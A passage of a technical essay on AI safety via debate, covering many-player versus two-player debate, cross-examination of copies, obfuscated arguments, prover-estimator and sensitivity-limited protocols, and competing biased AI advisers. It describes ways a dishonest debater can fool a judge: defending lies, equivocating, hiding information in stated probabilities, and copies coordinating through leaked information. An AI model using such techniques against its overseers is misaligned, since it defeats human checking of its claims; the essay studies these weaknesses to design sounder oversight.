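| The first says that no colouring exists | $1 | not asked |
| The first gives a colouring and the second accepts it | $2 | $1 |
| The first gives a colouring and the second finds a real fault | $0 | $2 |
| The first gives a colouring and the second names a fault that isn't there | $2 | $0 |

The second expert, who moves last, accepts a good colouring, since $1 is better than nothing, and reports a bad one to get $2. The first expert therefore offers a colouring only if it is good.

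We can turn this into a game between pairs by calling the experts Alice₀ and Alice₁, halving the payments so that they fit between −1 and 1, and adding two silent Bobs. When the colouring is good, Alice₀ scores 1, Alice₁ scores 0.5, Bob₀ scores −1 and Bob₁ scores −0.5. Each pair's scores add up to zero, and the game works as it did before. Alice₁ still checks Alice₀, because she earns more by finding a fault. Bob₀'s interests are directly opposed to Alice₀'s, but he can't check her because nothing he says would count.

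Making each pair zero-sum therefore does not by itself keep the debaters honest. The two debaters who each get 1 point if their answers about the primes match can still agree on 9 if they become Alice₀ and Alice₁ and each has a silent partner. Bob₀ would gain if the judge learned that 15 is not prime, but the judge is not listening to him. In a two-player debate, Bob keeps Alice honest because his statements can lower her score. Someone designing a pair-per-step debate should check that each Bob's statements can lower his Alice's score, as well as that their rewards cancel.

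The construction also implies that if two players could simulate every pair-per-step debate, they could simulate every finite many-player game in which the moves are statements. Such games may have several equilibria with different scores, so there may be no single result to reproduce.

### One Alice with the total score

Replacing many debaters with two fails if a single Alice simply makes all the Alices' statements and receives the sum of their scores, while Bob receives the negative of that sum. An example with invented numbers shows how.

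Suppose Alice lied or made an honest mistake at step 0, and Bob has questioned it. At step 1 she can concede or defend her claim. If she concedes, she loses step 0 for certain and scores 0 at step 1. If she defends it, the judge has a 40% chance of believing her and giving her +1 for step 0; otherwise she gets −1. Either way, her defence is poor and earns −0.5 at step 1.

| At step 1, Alice | Average score for step 0 | Score for step 1 | Total |
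|---|---|---|---|
| concedes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| defends the lie | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The single Alice defends the lie because −0.7 is better than −1. An Alice₁ who earns only the score for step 1 concedes because 0 is better than −0.5. With these scores, the single Alice defends any lie with more than a 25% chance of surviving.

The difference can also affect the opening statement. Suppose that the truth sounds implausible and would earn −0.8 at step 0 and 0 at step 1. Alice₀ tells the truth because she expects Alice₁ to concede any lie, which would leave Alice₀ with −1. The single Alice lies, since she expects −0.7 from lying.

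Rewarding Alice for only one step, chosen at random, doesn't help. If the step is chosen after the debate, her average reward is half the total, which is −0.5 for conceding and −0.35 for defending, so she still defends the lie. If step 0 is announced in advance, she has even more reason to defend it. If step 1 is announced, she no longer cares whether her statement at step 0 is true, only whether it makes step 1 easier.

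Giving the later step more weight can make Alice concede, but no choice of weights gives the right behaviour in every debate. In the example, she concedes if step 1 counts more than 1.6 times as much as step 0. Suppose that in another debate she can leave out an important detail at step 0, which loses her 0.3 there and gains her 0.4 at step 1. Alice₀ would not do this, but the single Alice will whenever step 1 counts more than 0.75 times as much as step 0. Any weighting that makes her concede in the first debate therefore also makes her leave out the detail in the second.

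Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with experts who share their earnings. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a team may answer some questions wrongly to earn more on the next ones. Previous designs often dealt with this by changing the size of the payments from round to round, which Chen and colleagues found difficult and somewhat artificial. Paying the experts separately made those changes unnecessary.

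Training one network to play every Alice, with a separate reward for each statement, would avoid the problem. But the network would then be playing ten debaters, so this would not be a two-player simulation.

### Working back from the end in limited memory

Under some conditions, there must be a two-player debate that settles what many debaters would say, even though a simple sum fails. The argument below combines the 2018 theorem about PSPACE with a standard method from game theory.

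The conditions are that the debaters speak one at a time in a known order, that everyone sees every statement, and that the number and length of statements grow at most polynomially with the length of the question. The judge must be a polynomial-time program that always gives the same scores to the same transcript. Ties also need a fixed rule, because a debater who scores the same either way may settle the result of an earlier pair.

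A computer can then find the outcome by applying this procedure to an empty transcript.

1. If the transcript is complete, run the judge and report the transcript and its scores.
2. If it is not, go through the next speaker's possible statements one at a time. Add each statement to the transcript and apply the whole procedure to the result.
3. Keep the reported transcript that gives this speaker the best score. If two are equal, keep the one whose statement comes first in alphabetical order. Erase the rest.

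The procedure takes an enormous amount of time but very little memory. Suppose that twenty debaters make one statement each and that a statement is 100 bits long, or about a dozen letters. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, but the computer examines them one after another. For each speaker, it only has to store the statement it is trying (100 bits) and the best transcript so far (2,000 bits). The total is 20 × 2,100 = 42,000 bits, a little over 5 kilobytes, plus the memory used by the judge program.

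A question such as "Does Alice₀ say 8?" is therefore in PSPACE, so by the 2018 theorem some two-player debate can settle it. Further debates could settle every other bit of the transcript and every score.

The two kinds of debate are in this sense equally powerful. Many debaters can simulate two, so they can settle everything in PSPACE, and the procedure shows that they can settle nothing beyond it. (Larger classes come within reach when some of the players cannot see each other's messages.)

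Researchers have proved similar results for other many-player games with public moves. Ismaili (2018), in *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games*, studied drivers who take turns choosing their next road and delay one another in queues. Finding the outcome is PSPACE-hard, and working back from the end finds it in polynomial memory. Drivers can go round in circles, so the search could have run forever. Ismaili avoided this by discarding any play in which a driver's delay exceeds the number of roads times the number of drivers, since that driver could have done better. Debates don't need this step because their length is already limited. In *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* (2018), companies make job offers and each worker accepts or refuses. Deciding whether the first worker accepts is PSPACE-complete, even if every preference list has at most three entries.

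The order of speaking matters to the argument. When Ismaili let drivers choose simultaneously without randomising, some games had no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Allowing random choices restores equilibria, but Etessami notes that in a game with three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which no ordinary program can write out exactly. This result therefore covers a pair-per-step debate in which Bobᵢ answers Aliceᵢ, but not one in which each pair speaks simultaneously.

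### What the guaranteed debate would look like

Alice and Bob can hold the promised two-player debate by arguing about the search itself. Alice states the result and writes out the contents of the computer's memory halfway through the search. They then repeatedly halve the disputed part, as in the primes debate, until the judge has a single step to check.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calculates how much work it takes to debate a computation like this one when some of its steps call for human judgement. If the computation takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the judge's work grows roughly as S log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. In the example, log T is a little over 2,000, so the dispute needs about 2,000 challenges and the judge's share is easy for a computer. But the honest debater's work grows as T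 log T, and T is more than 2²⁰⁰⁰, so no debater could ever know what the memory contains halfway through such a search.

A more direct method is for the two debaters to argue about what the twenty would say. This method does not come from the published literature, but it is easy to check that it is correct.

1. Alice writes out a complete many-player transcript, with everyone's scores, and claims that best replies would produce it.
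2. Bob may dispute one of the scores. The judge then scores that one speaker, and this decides the debate.
3. Otherwise, Bob may pick a speaker and name a different statement that would have served that speaker better. Alice must write out how the debate would have continued from there, again with scores. If the speaker does better in her new version, she loses.
4. Bob may now object to a later speaker in the new version, and so on. If he runs out of objections, Alice wins.

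If Alice's transcript is right, she can answer every objection by truthfully describing what would have followed. If it is wrong, Bob can find the last speaker in it who did not give a best reply and name a better statement. Everything after that point in the transcript is correct, so Alice must either show the speaker doing better, and lose, or invent a false continuation. Bob then objects to that continuation in the same way. Each objection permanently settles at least one more statement, so after at most twenty objections Alice can no longer include an error.

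In the earlier example, with the average scores treated as the judge's scores, Bob wins if Alice claims that Alice₀ lies and Alice₁ defends the lie, because he can reply that Alice₁ would have scored 0 by conceding. If Alice instead claims that Alice₀ tells the truth and scores −0.8, Bob can object that lying would have scored higher. Alice answers that Alice₁ would then have conceded, leaving Alice₀ with −1, and Bob has no good objection to that.

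So two debaters can work out what twenty ideal debaters would say, but they do not behave as the twenty would. Alice₁ is free to admit Alice₀'s mistake only inside the imagined debate. The real Alice receives one verdict for everything she has written, so if she has described Alice₁'s reply wrongly, she has the usual motive to defend the description.

### What would make a simulation natural

Irving and colleagues used the word "natural" in a similar way when discussing simulations that involve chance, such as a weather forecast. A dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks reasonable but the final result is very unlikely. Fixing all the random numbers as part of the question is an easy fix in theory. But they thought that practical debaters probably could not learn the resulting debate, especially in a chaotic system, and left finding a natural one as an open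 problem. By "natural" they probably meant something close to "learnable". Later work on debate makes parts of that idea more exact, and the tests proposed here draw on that work.

A simulation should not require anyone to solve the many-player game first, because a judge who could solve it would not need a debate. Without this condition the problem is trivial. The judge could find the best replies by working back from the end of the game, then take a point from Alice or Bob each time either departs from them. Both would then say exactly what the separate debaters would have said, after every history.

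The two debaters should also respond to a mistake as the many debaters would, since handling mistakes was the main reason for having many. The test is to plant a false statement early in a debate and see whether the next speaker corrects it. A single Alice with the summed score fails this test, and so does the real Alice in the debate about imagined speakers.

The amount of computation an honest debater needs also matters. The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues called too strong in their paper on prover-estimator debate. The doubly-efficient version requires an honest debater to win using polynomial computation, even against a dishonest debater with no limit. A fair standard for a simulation might be that each of the two debaters needs at most a modest multiple of the ability of the debaters they replace.

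Debating the search fails this requirement by an astronomical margin. Arguing about the twenty speakers comes closer, because a debater who can find the best reply at any step only has to do so about twenty times to check a transcript. But twenty real debaters would make mistakes and still produce a debate, while the two debaters would be arguing about perfect play, which neither can compute. Bob might be sure that a transcript is wrong but not know which speaker made the mistake, much as the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments could not locate the flaw in a huge argument.

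A simulation should work when the judge is a person, so it can ask the judge for verdicts but cannot rely on a formula that predicts them. This rules out some of the best-known tools in complexity theory. A single untrusted expert can convince a polynomial-time checker of any result in PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem fails once the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Competing debaters can still convince the checker in that case. The debate about imagined speakers works well with a human judge because the judge has to score at most one speaker in one transcript, although scoring a statement in the middle of a debate may be difficult.

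Honesty should also be the best strategy against every opponent and on every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-player protocol with this property. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can beat any dishonest Alice, but his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect the stronger property to make training much more stable.

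The hardest test may be whether the result survives small errors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, but no more than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts do not support the claim. Bob can check one of those she counts at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper would be enough to make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

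The debate about imagined speakers is extremely sensitive to error, because Alice's transcript is right only if no speaker had anything better to say. With twenty speakers and 1,000 possible statements each, she is making a claim about 19,980 alternatives, and an error about any one of them can overturn it. A Bob who picked an alternative at random might have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding the error. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, even an honest Alice would lose for arguing this way.

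There may be no general way round this. Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of queries needed when a protocol can only ask for human judgements and has no information about how people reach them. If the best available breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a false part takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. For the two-thirds claim ρ is 4, so three levels take about 64 queries, compared with 970,299 for checking 99 papers at every level. With ρ near 20,000, even two levels need about 400 million. If some many-player debates can't be simulated with fewer queries than this, two debaters of limited ability can simulate only debates in which a few wrong replies would not change who wins.

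## Debaters with partners or separate copies

Two debaters can settle anything that a long line of debaters can, provided everyone sees every message. This changes when some debaters on the same side cannot talk to each other. If they are lying, they may contradict one another, and the other side can point this out to the judge. A debater's partner may be another person, another model, or a separate copy of the debater. Barnes and colleagues came to use this arrangement because of a problem in their debates between people.

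### The iceberg problem

One of their physics puzzles concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater, whom we can call Alice, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it pushes aside more water and the tub overflows. In this argument, "the iceberg" can mean either the ice and the air together or only the ice that remains.

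| Alice's step | If "the iceberg" means ice and air | If it means only the ice |
|---|---|---|
| The iceberg's displacement increases | false | true |
| So the water spills over | follows | does not follow |

Neither meaning makes both steps correct, but Alice could always choose the one that made the challenged step correct. Bob could try to explain this to the judge, but his arguments were limited to 250 characters, and such explanations did not work reliably. The judge could not just punish ambiguity either, because honest arguments that short are also ambiguous.

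### Questioning a copy

The group's remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice as she was when she made a statement.

1. Bob chooses something Alice said earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of Alice from just after she made the statement answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing later, so it does not know which step Bob will attack.
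3. Bob may ask the question several times, perhaps ten. This happens outside the debate and takes none of the judge's time.
4. Bob decides what to challenge. In place of an argument, he may show the judge his question and one of the answers.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copies whether the displacement includes the air. If they usually say it covers only the ice, he attacks the claim that the water spills over. If they include the air, he attacks the first step, because the air escapes and does not sink. If they avoid the question, he can show the judge that they avoided it.

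Barnes and colleagues also tried the rule on the debate about the primes up to 20. Alice has to defend a count of 5 primes up to 10, and she says that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of her three primes up to 5. If the range leaves out 5, 7 is the only prime in it. Alice's copy has to choose a meaning before Bob objects. In their example, the copy chooses the range that leaves out 5, so Bob disputes the count of two.

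Copying a language model is easy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that one can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed from what it reads. The copy is in effect a partner who shares Alice's score but cannot talk to her. (In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" for Bob's pointing to one wrong step in a computation, which involves no copies.)

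### Records too long to read

Copies matter most when Alice's claim rests on a record that nobody could write out in the debate. For example, suppose Alice says she has coloured four points with three colours so that no two linked points match. This is impossible, because every point is linked to every other, but the judge only has time to hear the colours of two points.

If Alice hears both questions, she can name two different colours and pass every time. If two copies answer one question each, and each point has a fixed answer, then two of the points must have the same colour. Bob knows how the copies will answer, so he asks about those two points and wins.

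If the copies choose colours at random, Bob can keep asking about the same point until two answers differ. When each copy has a 60% chance of saying red and a 40% chance of saying blue, ten questions produce both answers in 99.4% of cases. Alice therefore has to settle on a complete colouring in advance or contradict herself, even though she never writes it down.

With four points, the judge could just ask for all the colours. But the same method works for a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, because naming one of them takes only 100 bits.

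The same difficulty arises with the record of a long computation. If the computer's memory is too large to write out each time the dispute is halved, Alice can only describe it. After two rounds, her descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Each half may then be correct under some reading of her description of the middle, even though no single reading makes both halves correct, so Bob cannot tell which half to challenge.

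With copies, Bob can ask for individual entries. He narrows the dispute to one faulty step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. Alice must either defend the faulty step or change an entry. If she changes one, a copy from the start of the debate will contradict her, because it does not know that this entry has become important.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. If the answer to a problem in NEXP is yes, it has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. The colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ points would be such a proof. Most computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

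The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, since Alice must settle on an enormous record and Bob must find the error in it. It also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. Barnes and colleagues justify this second assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model, so that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say.

They suspected that the game has no equilibrium under this arrangement. Alice benefits from being unpredictable to Bob but predictable to her own copies, and Bob is the same model as those copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where partners have no secret way to coordinate and lose unless they make the same move.

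Neither team has a safe plan, because every plan loses to some other plan. Partners who choose separately can be sure of matching only if they always play one particular move, which the other team can beat. If they sometimes fail to match, they lose on average against the three possible fixed moves, so at least one of those moves beats them. Barnes and colleagues thought the lack of a safe plan might make training strange or unstable.

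### Two teams of two people

People cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so debates between people need a substitute. One option is to replay the debate from an earlier round. If Bob asks Alice about a round and her answer surprises him, she confirms the answer and they restart from that round. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could go back repeatedly.

The other option uses two teams of two, Alice and Alice\* against Bob and Bob\*.

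1. Alice\* and Bob\* leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. The two debaters may write notes about what they mean, which both can read but the judge cannot.
2. In round 5, Bob asks about something Alice said in round 2. He suspects that her answer depends on what has happened since, so he challenges it.
3. Alice\* reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question.
4. Bob\* reads the whole debate and sees both answers. If he correctly guesses which one came from Alice\*, Bob's team wins.

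If Alice has been honest and her notes are clear, the two answers should look alike, and Bob\* can only guess.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method, and commenters soon found weaknesses. A team with only a 20% chance of persuading the judge would do better to make a baseless challenge, because a blind guess wins half the time. A challenge also lets Bob\* read the debate, which may help his team later. One commenter suggested using yes-or-no questions and making Alice's team lose if the partners disagree. But then Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would often answer differently.

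Requiring several correct guesses might help, although nobody in that discussion proposed it. If Bob\* had to be right about five questions in a row, a baseless challenge would succeed about 3% of the time. A challenge against a liar whose answers he could recognise 90% of the time would still succeed 59% of the time. In a simpler version, the absent partner answers in Alice's place, so nobody has to guess and Alice has a reason to leave clear notes.

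### What the players can see and remember

Complexity theorists studied separated players long before AI debate. They call the judge a verifier and the players provers, and assume the provers have unlimited computing power. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) compares several of these models. The table adds two from related work.

| Players | What they see and remember | What they can settle |
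|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | every message | PSPACE |
| Partners on one side | their own messages | NEXP |
| Two rivals | their own messages | EXP |
| Two rivals who forget, or two rival teams | part of their own side's messages | at least EXP^NP |
| Experts with separate payments | their own messages | P^NEXP |

In the NEXP result, the partners are like two suspects being interviewed by police in separate rooms. They may agree on a story beforehand, but neither hears what the other is asked. There is no Bob to find inconsistencies, so the judge has to choose questions likely to expose them. Chen and colleagues note that if all the partners saw every message, they could do no more than a single prover.

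When two rival debaters send the judge private messages, neither knows what the other has said. This raises the complexity class from PSPACE to EXP. It is no higher than EXP because each debater remembers everything it has said, which lets a computer find the best strategies in exponential time. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 post that ranks proposals for training AI by complexity class, also puts market making at EXP, between ordinary debate and debate with cross-examination.

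A rival who forgets its earlier answers is much like a set of separate copies. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, describes the same game as a contest between two teams. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had proved that this game can decide at least the problems in EXP^NP, which a computer could solve in exponential time if it got instant answers to questions in NP. EXP^NP contains NEXP, so cross-examining both sides might take debate beyond NEXP, although the two models differ in their details.

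Gutoski's theorem shows that the benefit of adding partners depends on really separating them. He considered partners who can coordinate their answers in ways that normally require communication, even though neither can use this to send the other a message. In the four-point example, such partners could always name the same colour for the same point and different colours for different points, while each separately named every colour a third of the time. They would pass every test even though no valid colouring exists. Gutoski proved that with one round of questions, two teams of two such players can settle only the problems in PSPACE, the same as one player on each side.

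Ordinary programs cannot coordinate in this way without communicating, but a small leak of information would be enough. If two copies of Alice know which of them is first and whether they have received the same question, they can pass every test by both saying red when the questions match and otherwise having the first say red and the second say blue. Anyone running cross-examination should therefore make sure that the copies share no information about each other's questions.

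### Experts with separate payments

The formal model closest to pair-per-step debate with own scores is the one Chen and colleagues published in 2017, in which each expert maximises its own payment. Their example with three colours used two experts. A more general protocol uses three experts and can solve the problems in P^NEXP. These are the problems a fast program could solve if it were given the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions from NEXP, where each question can depend on earlier answers.

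1. The first expert gives the final answer, along with an answer to every question the program will ask.
2. The judge runs the program using those answers. If its result differs from the final answer, the first expert gets −1 and the others get 0.
3. Otherwise, the judge picks one question at random and puts it to the second and third experts.
4. If the second expert says no, both get 0.5. If the second expert says yes, the judge questions the two separately, as in the police interview. Both get 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail.
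5. The first expert gets 1 for having given the same answer to that question as the second expert, and 0 otherwise.

When the true answer is yes, the second and third experts can always pass and get 1. When it is no, they pass with probability at most 1/3, so falsely saying yes gets them at most −1/3 on average, and they do better to say no and get 0.5. The first expert can therefore expect the other two to be honest, and does best by being honest too.

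The experts need separate payments because the answer to one question can determine which questions come next. Suppose the program asks three questions, and the true answer to the first is no. An honest answer leads to two more questions whose answer is no, while a false yes leads to two whose answer is yes.

| First expert's answer to question 1 | First expert's average payment | Average total for all three |
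|---|---|---|
| An honest no | 1 | 2 |
| A false yes | 0.67 | 2.33 |

The lie raises the total because the other two experts earn more on questions whose answer is yes. A team that shared the total would lie, but a first expert who cares only about its own payment would not. In the 2015 model, the experts do share a total. If a wrong answer must reduce the team's payment by a noticeable amount, they can settle only problems for which the program fixes all its questions in advance.

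This suggests rewarding an early speaker in pair-per-step debate for agreeing with later speakers who answer separately, while ensuring that the later speakers gain nothing by supporting or contradicting the early one. But the penalty for lying may be too small to detect easily in noisy training. If the program asks 100 questions, the first expert's average penalty for one false answer is only 0.01. Similar theorems are also known to fail when the computation consults human judgement, so the mathematical techniques behind the separate questioning in step 4 probably fail there too.

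### What separation does not fix

Using separate copies does not restrict which true things a debater chooses to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a form of debate with cross-examination in which Alice states a probability for each step of a computation. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, Alice can shift them slightly to convey information unrelated to the question and still win with a correct answer. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduced the problem by having Bob check for errors that persist over several rounds.

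A more serious problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether a 2,048-bit number is prime. Fast tests can show that it is composite without finding its factors. Alice can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to say which, and much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to do that.

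Cross-examination cannot help Bob here, because Alice's copies don't know where the factors are either. Whichever range he asks about, they will all say it contains no factor, so they will never contradict one another.

Barnes had the same difficulty when she played both sides of a debate on a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that, without friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she argued the dishonest side, she had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and when she argued the honest side, she could not say what was wrong with it.

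Debates about counting can go wrong in this way too. Suppose the debaters can count the primes in a short range exactly but can only estimate the number in a long one. Alice gives a total that is 8 too high and splits the excess evenly each time she halves the range. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so he has to guess. After ten halvings there are 1,024 short ranges, and at most 8 of them contain an error, so Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching one.

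More Bobs would help only by dividing the search among them. A team of 1,024 could check every short range in this example. But the smaller factor of a 2,048-bit number can be anything up to 2¹⁰²⁴, and no team could search that many possibilities.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate deals with this problem using just two debaters. Bob only has to give probabilities for Alice's claims, so he doesn't have to find the flaw.

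Suppose that Alice supports a false conclusion with four claims, that exactly one of them is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob can express this by giving each claim a probability of 0.75 and the conclusion, which requires all four to be true, a probability of 0. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 0.75 is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, for an average of zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the individual claims that Bob does not.

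Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can always find probabilities that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The multiple grows quickly with the number of claims per step. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

The protocol uses a separate copy only in the last round, when a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the pieces of evidence that the human checks. This prevents Alice from adapting the evidence to the dispute.

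An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her claims cannot greatly change the probability of her conclusion. Specifically, if each claim's probability changes by at most ε, the conclusion's probability may change by at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. If her argument is unstable, a dishonest Bob could defeat her by making many of his probabilities slightly too low. The protocol rejects a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The original 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem.

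Even with a stable argument, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be tiny. Under the theorem, an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. Training would have to detect this difference despite the randomness in the rewards.

### Ruling out delicate arguments

Li and colleagues published a protocol in 2026 that covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her conclusion into claims. Bob then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one claim at random for the next round. He does not need to know which claims are false.

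If Alice is wrong that most of the 99 papers in the example support her conclusion, at most 49 of them do. The more papers she says support it, the more of them she must be wrong about.

| Papers Alice counts as support | How many must be wrong if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

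If the rules require at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If she claimed 65, she would lose at once, even if she was right about every one.

In other arguments, some claims matter more than others, so Bob should not pick each with equal probability. He can calculate the best probabilities with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. For any set of wrong claims that would overturn the conclusion, these probabilities give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

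If there are three levels, each with a one in four chance of success, the chance of catching a lie in a single debate is 1 in 64. Catching it with 95% probability would take 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement.

The argument about prime factors fails under these rules. If Alice splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, one false claim can overturn her conclusion, so the argument is far too sensitive. If she splits them in half each time, each step is acceptable, but she needs about 1,000 levels to reach single numbers. The designer can rule out this second approach by limiting the number of levels.

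Many honest arguments would fail as well. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 100 lemmas (intermediate results) is as sensitive as the claim about 100 ranges. The protocol is better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, where a few mistakes would not matter.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether a version of prover-estimator debate could bring back counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without bringing back obfuscated arguments. It also asks whether techniques from proofs with several provers could help.

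Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of human judgements, which suggests that extra copies of Alice would not be enough. The limit holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge, and can question Alice as much as he likes. The proof also seems to work with many copies of Alice, since they can all defend the same false record without contradicting one another. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

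## One debater for each answer

In theory, a question with hundreds of possible answers, such as where to go on holiday, needs only two debaters rather than one for each answer. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice names any destination, Bob names any other, and the judge only has to decide which of the two is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so she can win only by naming the best.

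This works only if Bob can think of the better answer, and if he and Alice are copies of the same model, he may well miss it too. The judge's comparisons must also form a consistent ranking. If the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska, Bob can beat whichever one Alice names, so his win is not evidence against her answer.

Using different models might help with overlooked answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared how well six models found mistakes in GPT-4's answers. If a perfect judge had picked the right model whenever two disagreed, a pair would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. A real judge would gain less, because the judge has to work out which model to believe.

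There is a stronger argument for having many sides when the AI systems have aims of their own.

### Advisers with different biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person can get good advice from several AI systems that all have the wrong aims. One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI advisers run by drug companies. Each adviser aims to help patients, but also to get the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug.

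This invented example shows how competition can help. Companies A and B each make one drug and run one adviser. Drug A is better for 60% of patients, and drug B is better for the other 40%. A patient gets 1 point of benefit from the better drug and 0.6 from the other. Each adviser values the patient's benefit as much as the doctor does, but also gets 0.6 points when the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

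| What the doctor prescribes | Patient's average | Adviser A's average | Adviser B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 0.84 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| The best drug for each patient | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.24 |

If adviser A were the only one, it would recommend drug A to everybody. The doctor would learn nothing from this and would prescribe drug A because it is the better guess. Suppose instead that the doctor tries both advisers and keeps the one whose advice gives the best results. Adviser B can win the doctor over by recommending the best drug for each patient, which raises its own average from 0.84 to 1.24. Adviser A can't win the doctor back with biased advice.

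Competition works here because the two biases cancel. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one adviser gets the extra 0.6, so the advisers' average score is always the patient's benefit plus 0.3. If company A ran both advisers, neither would have a reason to improve, because both would prefer 1.44 to 1.36. More advisers help only if their biases differ in the right way.

Collina and colleagues state the condition as follows. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value of the same outcome to adviser i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

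|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' aims is within ε of the user's aims, apart from a constant c. In the drug example, both weights are ½, c is −0.3 and ε is 0. Under this condition, a user who picks the best single adviser does at most 2ε worse, in any equilibrium, than with a perfectly aligned adviser.

To prove this, suppose the user is getting less than that. Any adviser could then win the user over by offering exactly what a perfectly aligned adviser would offer. In an equilibrium no adviser gains by doing so, so each scores at least as well in the equilibrium as it would by switching, and so does the weighted average of their scores. But this average matches the user's own score to within ε, so the user can't be losing more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. The weights have to exist, but the user doesn't need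 to know them.

If the user consults all the advisers instead of choosing one, the proof needs an extra assumption, for instance that a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the user enough to identify the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker assumption, for a user who always reports their beliefs honestly and chooses actions partly at random.

Biases might cancel because developers have rival commercial interests, or because they all aim for the user's values and miss in random directions. With 10 possible actions and 100 possible states of the world, the paper's formula gives a 95% probability that a plain average over 530 advisers comes within 0.1 of the user's values for every combination of action and state. This assumes that the advisers' errors are independent, which would not be true of 530 copies of one model.

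In one experiment, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to imitate imperfect attempts at the same values. The best weighted average of the resulting sets of ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. In a similar test on films, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. On the films, the plain average did worse than the best single set, so unequal weights can be necessary. In simulations of small markets with up to six advisers, the user's worst equilibrium never fell below the guarantee, and adding a second adviser usually brought a large improvement.

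All of this assumes that the advisers find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from their advice. It also assumes everyone shares the same values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different values, using a condition that also covers advisers who care about how many users take a particular action.

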